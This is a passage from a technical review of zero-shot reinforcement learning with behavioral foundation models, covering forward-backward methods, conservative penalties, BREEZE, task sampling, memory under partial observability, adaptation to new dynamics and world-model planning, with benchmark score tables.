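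They then drew 100,000 transitions from each of three ExORL datasets and tested 17 tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot, a robot arm and a point in a maze. FB averaged 99 out of 1,000, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. The two conservative versions beat CQL by 11% and 20%, although CQL trained on each task's own rewards. But 148 is still low, and when the data came from random actions, the penalties made little difference. With the full datasets, all three versions scored about the same, so the penalties do little harm when the data is good.

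Narrow data was harder. On D4RL recordings of agents practicing one kind of movement, FB reached only 10% of CQL's score. VC-FB scored 6.8 times as high as FB, still about a third below CQL. FB did much better on D4RL in the RLDP experiments described earlier, where training also rewarded the policy for imitating recorded actions. Imitation keeps the policy close to the data, so it probably corrects some of the same errors as VC-FB.

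Fine-tuning on better data doesn't easily repair a model pre-trained on poor data. Jeen pre-trained models on 100,000 random transitions and then fine-tuned them on the full exploratory dataset. After 250,000 updates they were no better than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning by acting in the environment didn't consistently improve them either. Those experiments changed the networks' weights, whereas Sikchi and colleagues improved returns by changing only the task vector.

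### Learning only from recorded actions

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) examined FB's predicted visit counts for two walker tasks. Many were negative, which is impossible for a count, and some were enormous. MC-FB's predictions were more plausible, but some were still negative and others enormous. The paper's method, BREEZE, avoids estimating the value of actions that aren't in the dataset.

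BREEZE trains an extra network, V(s, z), to estimate the value of the best recorded action in each state. It uses the expectile loss, which HILP also uses, and penalizes underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. Suppose the data for a state contains two actions equally often, with values 4 and 10. Minimizing ordinary squared error would give their average, 7. Minimizing the expectile loss gives 9.94, the solution to 0.99(10 − V) = 0.01(V − 4). This is close to the maximum, and calculating it doesn't require the value of any unrecorded action.

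FB implementations usually include a second loss that trains F·z directly as an action value. BREEZE uses V in that loss, but the main FB loss still depends on the policy's own next action, so the policy also has to stay near the data. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds V for the current task. It is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise. Such a model can represent two separate good choices, like passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, without averaging them into an action that hits the obstacle. BREEZE draws several candidate actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest F·z. F and B also use attention, which lets a network relate different parts of its input.

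The table combines results from both papers. The BREEZE paper's figures here are plain averages over three robots and four datasets. The two papers used different tasks, so only scores within a row are comparable:

| Test | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions, Jeen and colleagues | 99 | 148 | 136 | – |
| 100,000 transitions, BREEZE paper | 193 | 211 | 198 | 311 |
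| Full datasets, Jeen and colleagues | 256 | 267 | 271 | – |
| Full datasets, BREEZE paper | 366 | 341 | 368 | 442 |

With little data, BREEZE scored 61% higher than FB. The conservative penalties helped much less here than in the earlier study, so their benefit depends heavily on the tasks and data. On the full datasets, HILP averaged 413, close to BREEZE. No method controlled the robot arm well, and BREEZE's best result there was 132.

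Removing the diffusion policy lowered the four-legged robot's score from 725 to 530 on one dataset but slightly raised the walker's. Enlarging FB's original networks did not help. The diffusion policy makes BREEZE slower to run. The reported scores are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Zheng and colleagues took them from the point in training where average performance on the test tasks was highest, and someone who didn't know those tasks in advance couldn't choose that point.

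### Which tasks to practice

The agent also needs task vectors to train on, and most methods draw them at random from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) argues that most of these directions have little relation to anything the agent can do.

Let ψ be a policy's successor features from the start of an episode, so that its return is ψ·z. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ψ across policies, the variance of their returns on one task is zᵀΣz. Averaged over random vectors z of length 1, this becomes

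(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ, and their sum is the total variation in behavior. Suppose policies differ in only two independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With 50 features, the average variance in returns is 2/50 = 0.04, and with 1,000 features it is 0.002. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same reward, and training noise can hide the difference. (If each added feature brought as much new variation as the others, the sum would grow with d and the average would not shrink.)

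The remedy is to derive task vectors from the data. The algorithm picks random stretches of recorded trajectories, sums the discounted features in each, and scales the sum to length 1. The resulting vector gives that stretch more reward than any other task vector of length 1 would, though another behavior may earn more on the same task. The algorithm then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors and draws its training tasks from the mixture.

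Across seven ways of learning features and three ExORL robots, training on vectors from the data raised scores by 20% on average. It remained fairly stable up to 1,000 features, while ordinary training got much worse above 100 and almost failed on the cheetah and the walker with 750 or more. FB with 512 features did well in the RLDP experiments, so having many features doesn't always cause failure. The baseline may also be weaker than usual practice, because common implementations of FB already take half of their training vectors from the features of stored states.

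Mixing random vectors back in lowered performance for almost every method. In Meta Motivo, by contrast, training only on vectors from motion clips lowered returns on reward tasks. The clips show a limited set of human movements, while Bendib and colleagues used data from an agent that sought novelty. They acknowledge that their training tasks can underrepresent behavior that is feasible but rarely recorded. Random vectors were also useful in the conservative penalty used by Jeen and colleagues, where the average on small datasets was 148 with random vectors and 108 with vectors taken only from stored states. The penalty has to cover any task that might come up, while the policy learns most from tasks on which its behavior makes a difference.

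### When part of the state is hidden

If F and the policy of an FB agent receive incomplete observations, the agent can't tell which state it is in or predict what will follow. If B receives them, the agent can misidentify the task. Suppose a sensor measures a robot's position but not its velocity, and the reward is 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. If the data contains both directions equally often at every position, B gives the two directions the same features, so their contributions to z = E[r(s)B(s)] cancel and the task vector is zero.

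Memory can recover some of this information. For example, two successive positions show the direction of movement. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) gave F, B and the policy separate recurrent networks, which update a summary as each new observation and action arrives. They trained on sequences of 32 steps. In this setup, a labeled example is a short history paired with the reward of its final state.

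They tested this by adding noise to the observations or by replacing 20% of them with zeros, which they call flickering. The scores average four tasks and five runs:

| Robot and fault | FB | FB with the last four observations | FB with memory | FB with the full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, noise | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Walker, flickering | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Quadruped, noise | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
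| Quadruped, flickering | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Cheetah, noise | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Cheetah, flickering | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |

Memory nearly removed the problem for the quadruped. It also helped the walker, but no more than supplying the last four observations did. On the cheetah it did no better than ordinary FB, and with noise its average was lower. Among the memory networks, gated recurrent units, an older design, worked best, and training collapsed when both F and B used transformers or another newer design.

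Memory can repair these faults relatively easily because the missing information usually reappears within a step or two. An object that stays out of sight for minutes would be harder to handle. The training data was also all highly exploratory, so it is unclear how well memory would work with the narrow data discussed above.

### Why a change in dynamics breaks successor features

A behavioral foundation model can adapt to a new reward because, as Asadulaev and colleagues put it, the successor measure "separates dynamics from rewards". This separation does not help the model adapt when the dynamics change.

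In the A-B-C example with a discount of 0.5, the policy of always moving right has successor features (1, 2) in A. If someone locks the door between B and C, the same policy stops in B, and its successor features in A become (0, 2). For the task vector (1, 0), the stored successor features predict a return of 1, but the agent gets 0. The prediction is wrong even in A, one step before the agent reaches the door.

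The reward is still valid because φ(s)·z depends only on the state the agent reaches, not on how it got there. For example, a reward for standing upright means the same thing on ice as on carpet. An agent could train a new policy on the original reward in the changed environment.

This only works if the features keep their meaning. Laplacian features encode which states were connected during exploration, so after a wall moves, a reward such as φ(s)·φ(g) can lead the agent along a route that is now blocked. Features can also be meaningless for objects that never appeared in the training data. Height and speed are more likely to keep their meaning than learned measures of travel time, which depend on the dynamics.

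### Adapting to new physics and layouts

An agent trained under several kinds of physics may be able to work out from recent experience which kind it is facing. A heavy robot moves less than a light one after the same motor command, so its past actions and movements contain information about its weight. Jeen and colleagues trained agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at the usual values and at twice those values.

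At normal values, which lie between the two training conditions, ordinary FB did well on the cheetah and the walker, but adding memory raised the quadruped's score from 551 to 767. Memory made a larger difference at twice the normal values, outside the training range, where it raised the cheetah's average from 369 to 586 and the quadruped's from 333 to 704.

Changes in layout can require different actions. Suppose the exit is on the left in one building and on the right in another. An FB agent that trains in both buildings without knowing which one it is in learns an average of the two futures, and the resulting policy may suit neither. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this interference.

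The Belief-FB method uses a transformer to turn a set of transitions from one environment into a short code h. The transformer learns this code by predicting the next state from the current state, the action and h, without rewards or environment labels. F receives h along with the task vector, while B stays the same for all environments. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent explores at random for one trajectory, computes h from it and then performs the task.

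An extension, Rotation-FB, also draws each environment's training task vectors from a region around its code h. This keeps policies for conflicting environments apart. The table gives average scores in environments that the agents had not seen in training:

| Method | Four rooms, new layouts | Point maze, new layouts | Ant, new wind directions | Moving objects, lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
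| FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| FB told each environment's number | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The version that received each environment's number scored at least 0.9 on the training layouts but failed on new ones, because a new number doesn't indicate where the walls are. Belief-FB's codes can generalize because similar environments produce similar transitions. In the ant test, for instance, the codes formed a circle that matched the wind directions, including the four missing from training.

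Both methods need enough variety in training and a long enough exploratory sample from the new environment. Performance improved until the agents had trained on about 25 layouts, and it was poor when the sample was shorter than a 100-step episode. Bobrin and colleagues note that random exploration could fail in more complex environments. The tests also don't show how many different tasks fit into one region of Rotation-FB's task vectors. The ant's only task was to walk forward as fast as possible.

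Another option is to search for a new task vector, as Li and colleagues did to help a humanoid balance with extra weight. This can help only if a pre-trained policy already suits the changed conditions.

### Planning with a world model

An agent can also adapt to a new reward by planning with a world model, which predicts the result of each action. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features, but small prediction errors can build up over a long simulation.

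World models also depend on the dynamics, but a local change can affect them less. In the A-B-C example, locking the door makes only one of the model's predictions wrong, the result of moving right from B. Once the agent corrects that prediction, it can plan as before, whereas the successor features of every policy that used the door need updating.

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful a world model is after exploration without rewards. They used a version of MuZero, which learns a partial model of the environment and searches through possible action sequences, and compared it with a Q-learning agent that had the same basic network but no model. Both agents explored with RND and then trained on task rewards, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

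In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, agents explored for 150 million steps and then had 1 million steps with rewards. The score below gives extra weight to rare achievements:

| Method while exploring | Method with rewards | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | World model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| World model | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | World model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
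| No exploration phase | World model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Using the world model in both phases worked best by a wide margin. To find out which learned parts mattered, Walker and colleagues reset some of them before training with rewards. Performance fell when they reset either the dynamics model or the policy, which the search uses to pick promising actions to consider. Keeping the old reward and value predictions made no apparent difference. They therefore suggest that methods that transfer only a world model could gain by transferring the policy too.

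In RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles the same objects in both phases, exploration sped up learning, mainly on harder tasks, but didn't improve final performance over training from scratch. Meta-World was a harder test because the new tasks used the same arm but unfamiliar objects. Exploring with a world model helped slightly for the first 20 million of about 85 million frames, but not after that. Exploring with Q-learning was worse than starting from scratch. The researchers suspect that knowing how the arm moves isn't enough when the objects are new.

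*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) later tested planning without further training on the task. It compared six methods on 23 datasets from two navigation environments viewed from above. Planning with a model that predicts learned features generalized best, including to new layouts after training on only five, and it worked well with poor data. The study covers only navigation, where a few numbers describe the agent's situation, so it doesn't show whether planning would also beat prepared policies on a humanoid with dozens of joints.
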